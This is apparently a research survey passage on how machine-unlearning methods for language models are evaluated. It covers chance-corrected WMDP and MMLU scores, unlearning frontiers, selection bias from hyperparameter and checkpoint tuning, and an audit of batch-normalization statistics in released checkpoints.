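A score well below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can reliably avoid the right answers only if it still has some information about them. Small deviations from 25% are uninformative, because a model that guesses on the 1,273 biology questions will score between 22.6% and 27.4% about 95% of the time.

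Chance correction measures both accuracies relative to 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The results below are for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. CUT is a forerunner of RMU by Li and colleagues, and LLMU and SSD are two earlier methods. MT-Bench rates conversational answers on a scale up to 10. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of above-chance accuracy that each method removed on WMDP's biology questions and the share it kept on MMLU.

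| Model | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Hazardous knowledge removed | General knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 58.5 | 7.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| SCRUB | 45.2 | 53.7 | 7.09 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 41.5 | 5.48 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| CUT | 29.3 | 57.0 | 7.20 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Without the correction, CUT would seem to remove only 55% of the hazardous knowledge, because 29.3 is 45% of 65.5. SSD would seem to keep 71% of the model's general knowledge, although it loses half of what MMLU can measure.

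The correction preserves the order of methods on each test but changes how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on the other. Zephyr starts 33.5 points above chance on MMLU but only 17.9 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions, where it scores 42.9%. After correction, a point on the cybersecurity questions therefore counts almost twice as much as a point on MMLU.

### A difference score sets an exchange rate

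Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods and gave each model a single score:

Unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in utility) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

Utility = MMLU / 4 + AGIEval / 4 + MT-Bench / 2

AGIEval is another multiple-choice test. The formula uses MT-Bench on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scores 0, and a model at chance on WMDP with no loss of utility scores 1. For example, representation rerouting (RR) lowers WMDP accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and utility by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96.

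Because the score subtracts one fall from the other, a point of WMDP accuracy counts as much as a point of utility. Removing one point of hazardous accuracy therefore offsets a loss of four points on MMLU, which makes up a quarter of utility, or a loss of 0.2 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. A hypothetical model that falls to chance on both WMDP and MMLU, with the other two tests unchanged, would score 0.78, as high as one of the eight real methods.

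Che and colleagues give MT-Bench half the weight because it is their only measure of fluency. The last column below shows the score with MMLU as the only measure of utility, so a point of MMLU counts as much as a point of WMDP.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench / 10 | Published score | Score with MMLU alone (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
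| ELM | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.71 |

RR's lead over ELM also depends on how utility is weighted against forgetting. ELM forgets slightly more but loses slightly more utility, so it would come first if a point of utility counted for less than about 0.9 points of WMDP accuracy. Part of ELM's advantage in forgetting comes from scoring 0.24 instead of 0.25, and both scores are consistent with guessing.

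The exchange rate also affects which checkpoint represents each method. Che and colleagues saved eight checkpoints per method, evenly spaced over training, and reported the one with the highest unlearning score. Suppose an early checkpoint has a WMDP accuracy of 0.40 and has lost 0.01 of utility, while a late one has an accuracy of 0.26 and has lost 0.13. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.69, so the late checkpoint represents the method. If utility loss counted double, the scores would be 0.62 and 0.40, and the early one would represent it. Readers who prefer a different exchange rate can't recalculate the ranking from the published table, because it omits each method's other seven checkpoints.

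### Drawing a frontier from a sweep

A frontier keeps results that a single score would leave out. The experimenter trains a method many times with different settings (a sweep) and plots forgetting against utility for every run. The method's frontier is the set of runs that no other run of that method dominates. Unlearning with Control compares methods at one level of retained performance, which is one slice through this plot.

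Shkabrii and colleagues drew frontiers for seven methods on eight benchmarks, including the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. One of the seven is their own, PINT, which trains the model so that its internal representations of a forget text reveal as little as possible about the next token. They began with each method's published settings and widened the range in both directions until some runs barely changed the model and others reached the target level of forgetting. Where a small change in a setting made a large difference, they added values in between. On each benchmark, they used the same training length, batch size and optimizer for all methods.

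They then put both axes on a common scale. Forgetting is 0 for the original model and 1 at the target, which on WMDP is 25% accuracy. Utility is the fraction of the original model's utility that remains after unlearning, with MMLU counted as accuracy above 25%. Neither value can exceed 1.

### The area under the frontier

Shkabrii and colleagues summarize a frontier as one number, the area under it. The frontier's height at each level of forgetting is the best utility among the runs that reach at least that level. For example, hypothetical method A has two settings, with (forgetting, utility) scores of (0.5, 0.95) and (0.9, 0.60), and hypothetical method B has one, at (0.7, 0.80).

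| Required forgetting | Best utility with A | Best utility with B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Above 0.7, up to 0.9 | 0.60 | 0 (not reached) |
| Above 0.9 | 0 (not reached) | 0 (not reached) |

Area of A = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.715

Area of B = 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56

A has the larger area, but B has the best harmonic mean, at 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.72 for A's two settings. A developer who needs forgetting of at least 0.7 should choose B, which keeps 0.80 of the utility instead of 0.60, but one who needs 0.9 can only use A.

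The area is the average utility a developer would get if every required level of forgetting from 0 to 1 were equally likely. Two thirds of A's area comes from levels up to 0.5, which are of little use to a developer removing knowledge about weapons, so that developer learns more from the frontier itself.

With a single setting, the area is forgetting times utility. Shkabrii and colleagues report one PINT result for Llama-3-70B, a much larger model. Accuracy falls from 53.0% to 27.6% on the cybersecurity questions and from 75.2% to 75.0% on MMLU. On their scale, forgetting is about 0.91 and utility about 1.00, for an area of 0.90.

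A frontier can also include useful settings that would never rank first on a difference score. Suppose A had a third setting at (0.7, 0.76). It lies slightly below the straight line between A's other two points, so at any exchange rate one of those two has a higher score. But a developer who needs forgetting of at least 0.7 would prefer it to A's setting at 0.9.

PINT has an average area of 0.95 over the benchmarks, with TOFU's three splits counted as one, and no other method exceeds 0.90. PINT is best or within 1% of the best on six of the eight benchmarks. Its largest lead is on a test where researchers added random noise to some of a model's training inputs. PINT makes the noise undetectable and keeps 91% of utility, while the best other method keeps 63%.

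The cap on forgetting prevents methods from gaining area by going past the target, but it also hides when they go past it. At a strong setting on TOFU, PINT mostly gives empty answers to questions about the forgotten authors, whereas the retrained model makes up plausible ones, yet both count as complete forgetting.

### Averaging over benchmarks

Areas on different benchmarks can have very different ranges, so for one of their charts Shkabrii and colleagues rescale the areas on each benchmark to give the best method 1 and the worst 0. The averages of 0.95 and 0.90 do not use this rescaling.

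A third method can reverse the order of two others, as it can with single metrics rescaled in this way. Suppose method X has areas of 0.80 and 0.60 on two benchmarks, and method Y has 0.70 and 0.68. The two cases below differ only in the worst method.

| Areas of the worst method | X, rescaled | Y, rescaled | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.58 | 1.00 and 0.20 | 0.83 and 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
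| 0.65 and 0.20 | 1.00 and 0.83 | 0.33 and 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Y wins clearly in the first case and X in the second, although their raw scores are the same in both. Before rescaling, X averages 0.70 and Y averages 0.69. Rescaling divides each benchmark's differences by the gap between its best and worst method, so the benchmark with the smallest gap gets the most weight. In the first case, the gaps are 0.60 and 0.10, so a difference of 0.01 on the second benchmark counts six times as much as on the first.

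Published results contain a similar effect. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing which training examples to forget and which to retain. It ranks them by distance from the ideal result, rescaled for how much the compared methods vary on each metric and how the metrics vary together. In one experiment, choosing examples at random leaves a word overlap of 0.440 with the text to be forgotten and 0.506 with the text to be kept, while choosing from correctly labelled examples gives 0.080 and 0.468. Random choice gets the smaller, and so better, distance, 54.3 against 56.1, although it forgets far less. Retention varies by only 0.038 among the six methods, so the rescaling magnifies a small advantage there. Without the rescaling, random choice would be clearly worse, at 0.66 against 0.54.

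Liu and colleagues advise using the distance together with Pareto optimality. That doesn't help here, because random choice has the highest retention of the six, which puts it on the frontier.

### More settings can only add area

An extra run can extend a frontier but never shrink it, so a method can gain area just from a larger search. If a method's utility falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.5 as forgetting rises from 0 to 1, the true area under the line is 0.75, but the measured area is 0.63 with two evenly spaced settings, 0.70 with five, and 0.74 with 20. Tuning budgets are hard to equalize because plain gradient ascent has only a learning rate to vary, while SimNPO has up to five hyperparameters.

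Noise also adds area, because a frontier keeps the runs that scored well by chance. If ten settings are equally good and random variation in utility has a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the ten scores will be about 0.03 too high on average. Shkabrii and colleagues used one shared random seed for the sweep. Rerunning only the settings on the frontier with new seeds would show how much of the area was due to chance, using a small fraction of the original compute.

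Chance correction magnifies this noise when the original model knows little. Using the Zephyr accuracies that Li and colleagues report, guessing gives a range of ±0.06 on the corrected scale for biology and ±0.11 for cybersecurity. Small differences between methods near the cybersecurity target are therefore unreliable.

### A stricter test moves every point

Even a complete and precise frontier depends on how forgetting is measured. Shkabrii and colleagues evaluated the same runs on MUSE's news articles with two forgetting measures. When they asked questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it forgot as much as the retrained model. When they tested word-for-word reproduction of the articles, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91% of utility intact, gradient ascent with 83% and RMU with 68%.

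In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) show a much larger change. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, then evaluated each resulting model in two ways. In the narrow evaluation, they asked about each fact directly and tested retention on questions the methods had trained on.

The strict evaluation also includes reverse and indirect questions. A direct question might ask how long after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reverse question says that a shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff and asks which one, and the indirect question refers to the event only as the disaster of January 1986. Including rewordings, there are 45 questions per fact, and the fact counts as still known if any answer reveals it. The retention questions are new to the model. Some are about related topics, such as Challenger's first flight,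 and others resemble the forget questions only in wording.

PDU uses a formal constraint to limit damage to the retain set. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. JensUn++ is the paper's improved version of JensUn. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Facts still known, narrow | Facts still known, strict | Retention, narrow | Retention, strict |
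|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 100 | 27.7 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 44.9 | 23.8 |
| JensUn | 0 | 12 | 26.9 | 45.7 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 76.5 | 40.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 92 | 46.4 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 26.1 | 46.9 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 24.1 | 47.1 |

Among the unlearned models, GradDiff, NPO and PDU form the frontier under the narrow evaluation, and GradDiff dominates JensUn++. Under the strict evaluation, JensUn++ dominates the other five and is alone on the frontier, so the two frontiers have no method in common.

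RMU goes from forgetting almost everything to forgetting nothing. Indirect questions alone raise the share of facts it still knows from 4% to 80%. This fits another finding by Peleg and colleagues, that RMU reacts to "Challenger" but not to "challenger". NPO and PDU fail mainly on the reverse questions. Retention changes just as much. GradDiff, NPO and PDU train on the answers to the retain questions, so they beat the original model on those questions but fall well below it on new ones.

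The strict evaluation has weaknesses too. One lucky guess in 45 questions makes a fact count as known, and there is no retrained model to measure how often that would happen. Each fact is worth four percentage points, so JensUn++ and JensUn differ by only two facts. The benchmark also comes from the same paper as the winning method. These weaknesses could not explain a rise of 80 points or more for three methods.

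Better training data also moved the points. When Peleg and colleagues trained the methods on reverse questions and a wider range of retain questions, the share of facts still revealed after NPO fell from 96% to 12%, and GradDiff's retention rose from 23.8 to 45.2. RMU still revealed every fact. A frontier therefore describes a method together with its training data. This supports the argument by Liu and colleagues that a better choice of examples can move the whole frontier.

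### What two axes leave out

A plot of WMDP against MMLU does not show fluency. Che and colleagues found that models unlearned with GradDiff and TAR keep about 70% of the original model's above-chance MMLU accuracy, so on such a plot they look damaged but usable. However, their MT-Bench scores fall from 0.78 to 0.13 and 0.12, respectively, and both models often struggled to write fluent text. Among the older methods tested by Li and colleagues, LLMU scores higher than SSD on MMLU (45.2 against 41.5) but much lower on MT-Bench (1.00 against 5.48).

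The same can happen on the forget set. In another experiment, Peleg and colleagues had a Ministral model unlearn four topics in succession. JensUn and JensUn++ had similar scores, with 4% and 3% of facts still known and retention of 47.9 and 50.1. But 73% of JensUn's answers to forget questions were gibberish, compared with none of JensUn++'s.

MMLU can also miss damage to knowledge closely related to the forget set. If a model fell from 60% to chance in one of the 57 subjects, its average would drop by only about 0.6 points. Li and colleagues therefore look separately at subjects such as virology and computer security. Shkabrii and colleagues tested a more extreme case, in which a model had learned the occupations and university majors of invented people and had to forget only the occupations. Both RMU and PINT brought accuracy on occupations close to chance. Accuracy on majors stayed at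 97% with PINT but fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even after tuning over layers and other settings.

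## Choosing hyperparameters and checkpoints on the metrics that are reported

Most papers report one model per method instead of a frontier. Researchers pick that model from a larger set, usually by comparing scores. If they then report the same scores, those scores tend to be too high, and the excess is largest for the methods with the most tries.

### What to tune on and what to hold back

As Dorna and colleagues argue, a developer can legitimately tune on the forget set, but that argument doesn't apply to everything in a results table.

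| Data or metric | Use for tuning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set as written | Yes | The developer has this data and must remove it |
| New wordings or new images of the same facts | Hold some back | They show whether the knowledge is gone or only the familiar form of it |
| Retain-set test data and general tests | Hold back | They stand in for everything else the model can do |
| Metrics that need a retrained model | Hold back | A developer with a retrained model could release that instead |

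How much the second row matters depends on what the model should forget. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) accept that testing on the training examples may be adequate for an exact string, such as a credit card number. But a landmark can appear in many photographs, from different angles and in different styles. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that vision-language models already know. Each concept has five images for unlearning and ten for testing, and the test questions use new wording.

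In one representative run, the model both forgot and retained better on the training images than on the test images, so scores on the training images made the method look better. The gap was much larger for questions with an image than for text-only questions. Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks. Five report scores on the same data that the methods train on, and the other three hold back only part of it.

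A similar gap can appear in text. In *ShadowBench*, NPO lowered Qwen3-8B's word overlap with the correct answers to direct questions from 0.31 to 0.11. The model still got 65% of multiple-choice questions right when they described the person or product without giving the name. In 92% of cases, its written reasoning reconstructed the name it was supposed to have forgotten. A developer who tuned only on direct questions would not see either of these last two results.

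The retain questions in GEMMU's test split cover the same facts as the training questions with different wording, so a method can learn the answers during training. GradDiff, which trains on the retain set, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions about retained concepts from 65.8% to 87.5%. This gain could offset damage elsewhere, and these questions don't test whether the model has lost facts that the retain set leaves out.

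### How far the best of several tries exceeds the truth

Suppose that all configurations of a method are equally good and that each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one score is less than *x* standard deviations above the truth. The chance that all *n* scores are below that point is Φ(x)ⁿ, and the average of the highest score follows from it:

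average excess of the best score = ∫ x × *n* × φ(x) × Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the normal bell curve. The result is in standard deviations of the noise.

| Number of tries | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 2.32 |

For example, suppose two identical methods have a true score of 0.60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. If one gets five tries and the other gets 20, their best scores will average about 0.635 and 0.656. The second method appears better by 0.021 only because it had more tries. SemEval's rule of ranking each team's best program out of five had the same effect.

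The excess grows slowly with the number of trials, so small differences between large budgets hardly matter. OpenUnlearning's search grids use 20 and 27 trials, a difference that changes the excess by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

Real searches usually inflate scores less than the table shows. Checkpoints from consecutive epochs of one run share much of their noise. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so ρ = 0.75 halves it. Some configurations are also truly better than others, so part of the gain from searching is real.

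The remedy depends on where the noise comes from. If a model scored well because the test happened to contain questions it could answer, testing it on new questions will remove the excess. If a training run went well by chance, the resulting model really is better and a developer can release it. But another run with the same settings will probably be worse, so testing a claim about the method requires new runs as well as new questions. Few papers include these. Chew and colleagues, for instance, use a single random seed throughout.

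### Selection rules in recent work

The selection rules in the table come from work published in 2025 and 2026. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses a substitute for its final metric, which takes too much compute to calculate for every trial.

| Source | How it picks the reported model | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenUnlearning | Highest harmonic mean of memorization and utility, both of which it also reports | Tuning on metrics that a developer could not compute | The reported scores are the best of many, and over-unlearning counts as success |
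| Rezaei and colleagues | Highest geometric mean on a 15% validation split | Most of the inflation from lucky questions | The validation set can be tiny, and the score needs a retrained model |
| Chew and colleagues | Largest gap between retain and forget scores on training data | Any influence of test data | Settings that overfit the training images can win |
| Yüce and colleagues | Highest score on a cheap substitute metric | Direct tuning on the final metric | The two metrics can disagree |
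| *ShadowBench* | Limits on forgotten answers and perplexity | Reporting an unchanged or completely broken model | A badly damaged model can pass |
| Five of the benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed | One configuration for all methods | Extra tries for a favoured method | The configuration may suit one method and disable another |

Rezaei and colleagues combine five measurements on the validation questions:

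validation score = (U² × F × R² × K × (1 − ES)²)^(1/8)

U is Model Utility and K is retention. F is the share of forget-set questions on which the GPT-4o judge does not match the model's answer to the true one, and R is the share on which the judge picks the retrained model's answer. Squaring U, R and the extraction strength term gives each double weight. A developer without a retrained model can't use the score because it includes R, but R penalizes over-unlearning, which OpenUnlearning's rule rewards.

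Validation uses 15% of the forget-set questions, which is 60 questions on TOFU's 10% split but only six on the 1% split, where a single answer changes F by 0.17. The published scores also appear to include the validation questions. On the 1% split, several methods have accuracies of 0.40 or 0.60, which are possible with all 40 questions but not with the 34 that should be left for testing. The accuracies on the larger splits also fit the full 200 and 400 questions. If so, the bias is small, because the validation questions make up only 15% of the total. A score that is 0.10 too high on them by luck would raise the reported score by 0.015.

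For each configuration in GEMMU, Chew and colleagues find the best epoch separately for people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and average the four scores. They choose the configuration with the highest average, then report each category at its own best epoch. A developer could do the same, since the rule uses only training data. But it favours methods whose scores fluctuate from epoch to epoch, because it takes the highest score in each of the four categories. It also can't distinguish a configuration that has removed a concept from one that has only suppressed five images of it. Chew and colleagues did not set aside validation images because they had only five images per concept, but they recommend doing so in larger benchmarks.

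Limits on forgetting and utility are easy to state in advance, but a loose limit can accept a model that has lost much of its utility. *ShadowBench* discards checkpoints with a perplexity above 100. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a perplexity of 4.7 before unlearning and 82.3 after NPO, so the unlearned model passes, even though its accuracy on a sanity check has fallen from 100% to 36.5%.

### When the tuning metric and the final metric disagree

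Yüce and colleagues introduce ATWU, which learns during unlearning how much each token in the forget set matters. They score the final models with GPT-5.4 mini, which judges answers to several rewordings of each question:

unlearning quality = relative fall in forget-set score − relative fall in retain-set score

The forget-set score takes the worst case across rewordings, so a fact counts as forgotten only if no rewording recovers it. One evaluation pass costs about $180 in fees, which is too expensive to repeat for every tuning trial. Tuning on TOFU instead uses retain-set extraction strength minus forget-set extraction strength. Each method gets 50 trials with a 1-billion-parameter (1B) model, followed by five learning rates with an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model.

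With this separation, a trial that wins because of noise in extraction strength won't necessarily get an inflated score from the judge. However, the search may optimize the wrong thing. The following results are for eight methods that weight tokens differently, on the 1B model and TOFU's 10% split.

| Method | Extraction strength gap (used for tuning) | Unlearning quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 0.717 | 78.1 |
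| FUNDIAL | 0.712 | 35.4 |
| SatImp | 0.704 | 60.7 |
| WGA | 0.696 | 41.5 |
| SEUL | 0.574 | 35.6 |
| ETW | 0.572 | 39.4 |
| SU-NGRAM | 0.559 | 39.7 |
| SU-LLM | 0.514 | 27.2 |

The two columns rank 20 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order (Kendall's tau 0.43). FUNDIAL almost ties with ATWU on the tuning metric but has less than half of ATWU's unlearning quality. One likely reason is that extraction strength requires an exact match. If a model repeats a whole answer but changes the last word, its extraction strength is zero, as if it had forgotten everything.

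The disagreement is even greater on the 1% split. WGA has the best extraction strength gap of the eight methods tested there but an unlearning quality of zero. DPO has the best unlearning quality, at 72.2%, but ranks sixth on the gap. With only 40 questions, some of this is noise. These comparisons are also between methods, and the substitute might work better for choosing among trials of a single method. Yüce and colleagues publish judge scores only for the selected trials, so readers can't check this.

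Settings chosen on one split can also fail on another. Yüce and colleagues tuned on the 10% split and reused the settings on the smaller ones. On the 1B model, JensUn has the highest unlearning quality of any method on the 10% split, at 82.8%. With the same settings on the 5% split, its unlearning quality is 2.7% and it loses 97% of its retain-set score.

### One learning rate, and one exception made by hand

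The second benchmark in *Learning What to Forget*, RWKU, tests knowledge of real public figures. For this benchmark, the paper tunes on word overlap with correct answers about neighbouring facts, which the model should keep, minus the overlap for facts it should forget. The table gives two of the top three learning rates for four methods, with all other settings held fixed.

| Method | Learning rate | Overlap, forgotten facts (lower is better) | Overlap, neighbouring facts (higher is better) | Difference | Selected |
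|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.053 | 0.445 | 0.392 | Yes |
| GradDiff | 2.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.033 | 0.346 | 0.313 | No |
| SatImp | 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.132 | 0.617 | 0.485 | No |
| SatImp | 4.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.069 | 0.533 | 0.465 | Yes |
| DPO | 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.499 | 0.590 | 0.090 | Yes |
| DPO | 2.70 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.435 | 0.450 | 0.015 | No |
| ATWU | 1.83 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.050 | 0.562 | 0.512 | Yes |
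| ATWU | 1.37 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.100 | 0.610 | 0.510 | No |

Multiplying GradDiff's learning rate by 2.3 lowers overlap with the forgotten facts by another 0.02, but it also lowers overlap with the neighbouring facts by 0.10. A paper that used the higher rate for its baseline would make GradDiff look much more destructive.

The rule picks the trial with the largest difference for every method except SatImp. Yüce and colleagues rejected SatImp's best trial because it had not forgotten enough, and used the second best. They disclose this choice, which was probably an attempt to be fair to a competing method, but they did not apply the same standard to DPO. DPO's selected trial leaves an overlap of 0.499, almost four times that of the rejected SatImp trial, and DPO's final unlearning quality is zero. SatImp finishes fourth of the eight methods on RWKU, at 48.0%, behind ATWU (58.7%), WGA (51.9%) and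 JensUn (49.3%). JensUn is only 1.3 points ahead, so the choice of trial could have changed SatImp's rank.

ATWU's two trials differ by only 0.002 on the tuning metric, but one leaves twice as much overlap with the forgotten facts as the other. Setting a limit on that overlap before the search would have settled both this case and the SatImp one without a manual choice.

### Tuning budgets differ in number and in range

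Rezaei and colleagues list every setting they tried on TOFU, so readers can compare how much tuning each method received. Each epoch of a training run counts as a candidate. For their own method, MSA, the candidates use different coefficients for two weight changes, one from forget data and one from retain data.

| Method | Candidates, 8B model | Training runs, 8B model | Candidates, 1B model | Training runs, 1B model |
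|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 20 | 4 | 60 | 6 |
| UNDIAL | 15 | 3 | 60 | 6 |
| GradDiff | 10 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| SatImp | 10 | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| RMU | 10 | 2 | 30 | 3 |
| MSA | 15 (the listed values give 18) | 2 | 25 | 2 |

By the earlier formula, choosing from 20 candidates instead of 10 gives NPO an advantage of at most about 0.33 standard deviations over GradDiff on the 8B model. The range of the search probably matters more. NPO was tried with two learning rates on this model, and GradDiff, SatImp and RMU with one each. On the 1B model, MSA, the paper's own method, had 25 candidates. Task Vector, a similar baseline, had the same number and the other methods in the table had more, so the count alone does not favour MSA.

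Searching too narrow a range of hyperparameters can do more harm than running too few trials. Chew and colleagues compared KL minimization and RMU on LLaVA at the same two learning rates. At 10⁻⁵, RMU was clearly better and KL minimization seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL minimization was better by a wide margin. In another test, they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to decline questions about certain fruits. Three of the four learning rates left its accuracy on those questions almost unchanged after eight epochs, and only the highest, 2 × 10⁻⁴, worked.

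They therefore searched separately for each method, but their own ranges may still be too narrow. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, so they selected 16 learning rates across the two models. Twelve of these are at the edge of the range searched, 11 of them at the top, so better values may lie outside it.

The results for KL minimization show why the range of learning rates searched matters. On LLaVA, the range went up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the search selected that value, and the method ranked third. On Qwen, the range stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵. The search again selected the highest value, but the method forgot almost nothing and ranked seventh. The two models may need different learning rates, so a higher rate might not have worked on Qwen. But until someone tests one, the seventh place is weak evidence against the method.

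Strong results can also come from hyperparameters at the edge of the search range. In *Learning What to Forget*, RMU's selected learning rate for the 8B model is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, close to the upper limit of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, and its selected layer is the lowest in the search. Shkabrii and colleagues avoided this problem by widening their ranges in both directions.

### Why the same method scores differently in different papers

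Researchers often report that their new method beats older ones, but later comparisons under a common procedure sometimes give a different result. In earlier work, MANU outperformed GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench. On GEMMU, GradDiff ranks first on LLaVA and second on Qwen, while MANU ranks sixth and fifth. We can't attribute this reversal to tuning alone, because GEMMU also uses different questions and tests knowledge from the original training instead of facts added by fine-tuning.

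Yüce and colleagues report a similar change. With their tuning budget, RMU has an unlearning quality of 85.9% on TOFU's 10% split with the 8B model, second only to ATWU (91.7%) among the methods that preserve fluency. They say this contradicts earlier literature and attribute the discrepancy to limited tuning budgets in that work. Wang and colleagues also found that older baselines do well once tuned, but the judge-based metric is new too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of the metric.

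Two papers report results for both NPO and SatImp on the same TOFU split with the same two sizes of Llama, so the results for these methods can be examined more closely.

| Model and source | Measure | NPO | SatImp | Which forgets more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, Rezaei and colleagues | Extraction strength (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.15 | NPO |
| 8B, Rezaei and colleagues | Judged forgetting (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.52 | NPO |
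| 8B, Yüce and colleagues | Judged forgetting, worst case (higher is better) | 0.48 | 0.79 | SatImp |
| 1B, Rezaei and colleagues | Extraction strength | 0.12 | 0.07 | SatImp |
| 1B, Rezaei and colleagues | Judged forgetting | 0.66 | 0.72 | SatImp |
| 1B, Yüce and colleagues | Extraction strength | 0.10 | 0.04 | SatImp |

The papers agree on the 1B model but not on the 8B model. The metric probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because extraction strength and the judge agree in both searches by Rezaei and colleagues. But those two searches were very different. On the 1B model, SatImp and NPO both had 60 candidates, two learning rates and ten epochs. On the 8B model, training lasted five epochs, and NPO had both learning rates but SatImp had only the lower one, 10⁻⁵. Yüce and colleagues trained for ten epochs and selected a learning rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SatImp on both models.

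SatImp's poor result on the 8B model is therefore probably due to tuning. Other differences remain, including separately fine-tuned starting models and different values of SatImp's own settings, so nobody yet knows how many points each cause contributes. To find out, researchers would have to score the models from both searches with both sets of metrics. They could then measure the effect of tuning by comparing the two searches under the same metric, and the effect of the metric by comparing the different scores for the same models.

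### An audit of 263 released checkpoints

A published number can depend on an unrecorded choice even after researchers select a checkpoint and fix its weights. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) studied one such choice in image classifiers with batch normalization. These networks rescale their internal signals using a stored mean and variance for each channel. The network estimates these statistics from the data that passes through it, and the optimizer never adjusts them directly.

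A retrained model's statistics come only from the retained data it was trained on. An unlearned model's statistics depend on the unlearning method. Some methods keep the original model's statistics, while others update them as the weights change. None of the releases in the audit records how its method handled the statistics.

Shen and Li started with checkpoints from two public releases and kept the 263 whose published accuracies they could reproduce to within two percentage points. For 221 of these, they then did the following:

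1. They left every trained weight unchanged.
2. They recomputed the stored statistics from a sample of retained data.
3. They measured accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets again.
4. They repeated this ten times with new samples.

A checkpoint counted as displaced only if all ten repeats raised its accuracy by more than 1.2 points, the typical spread between random seeds in the main release. If a checkpoint's median shift were exactly 1.2 points, each repeat would have an even chance of exceeding it, and the chance of all ten doing so would be 1 in 1,024. The analysis also corrected for testing many checkpoints at once.

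Forget-set accuracy moved past the margin for 47 of the 221 checkpoints, retain accuracy for 39 and test accuracy for 40. The median shift in forget-set accuracy among the 47 was 2.2 points. The count of 47 depends on the margin, but not drastically. It is 56 with a margin of 1.0 point and 31 with a margin of 1.5 points.

One family of 45 checkpoints, all from the same type of method, had an average shift of 0.83 points, with a confidence interval within the margin, but eight of the 45 were still displaced. A small average can include some large shifts. For example, if 37 checkpoints moved by 0.5 points and eight by 2.4, the average would be 0.84. A developer releases one checkpoint, and the family average is little help in judging whether that checkpoint is displaced. Shen and Li also tried three ways to predict which checkpoints would move without running the test, and none worked across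 methods.

The displaced checkpoints had statistics that no longer matched their weights, because the weights kept changing while the network accumulated the statistics. Surviving traces of the forget set do not appear to have caused the displacement. When Shen and Li replaced some of the retained images in the sample with forgotten ones, forget-set accuracy changed by only 0.015 points on average, and by 0.057 points when they included the whole forget set.

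These shifts can change a verdict. In one of the releases, a checkpoint passes if its forget and test accuracies differ by at most 5 points. Recomputing the statistics raised this difference from 4.1 to 5.7 points for one checkpoint, which then failed. Such cases are rare. Fourteen verdicts changed at first, but only two of those changes held up under both of the stricter checks. Of 32 comparisons between pairs of methods, none reversed on forget-set accuracy and three reversed on test accuracy.

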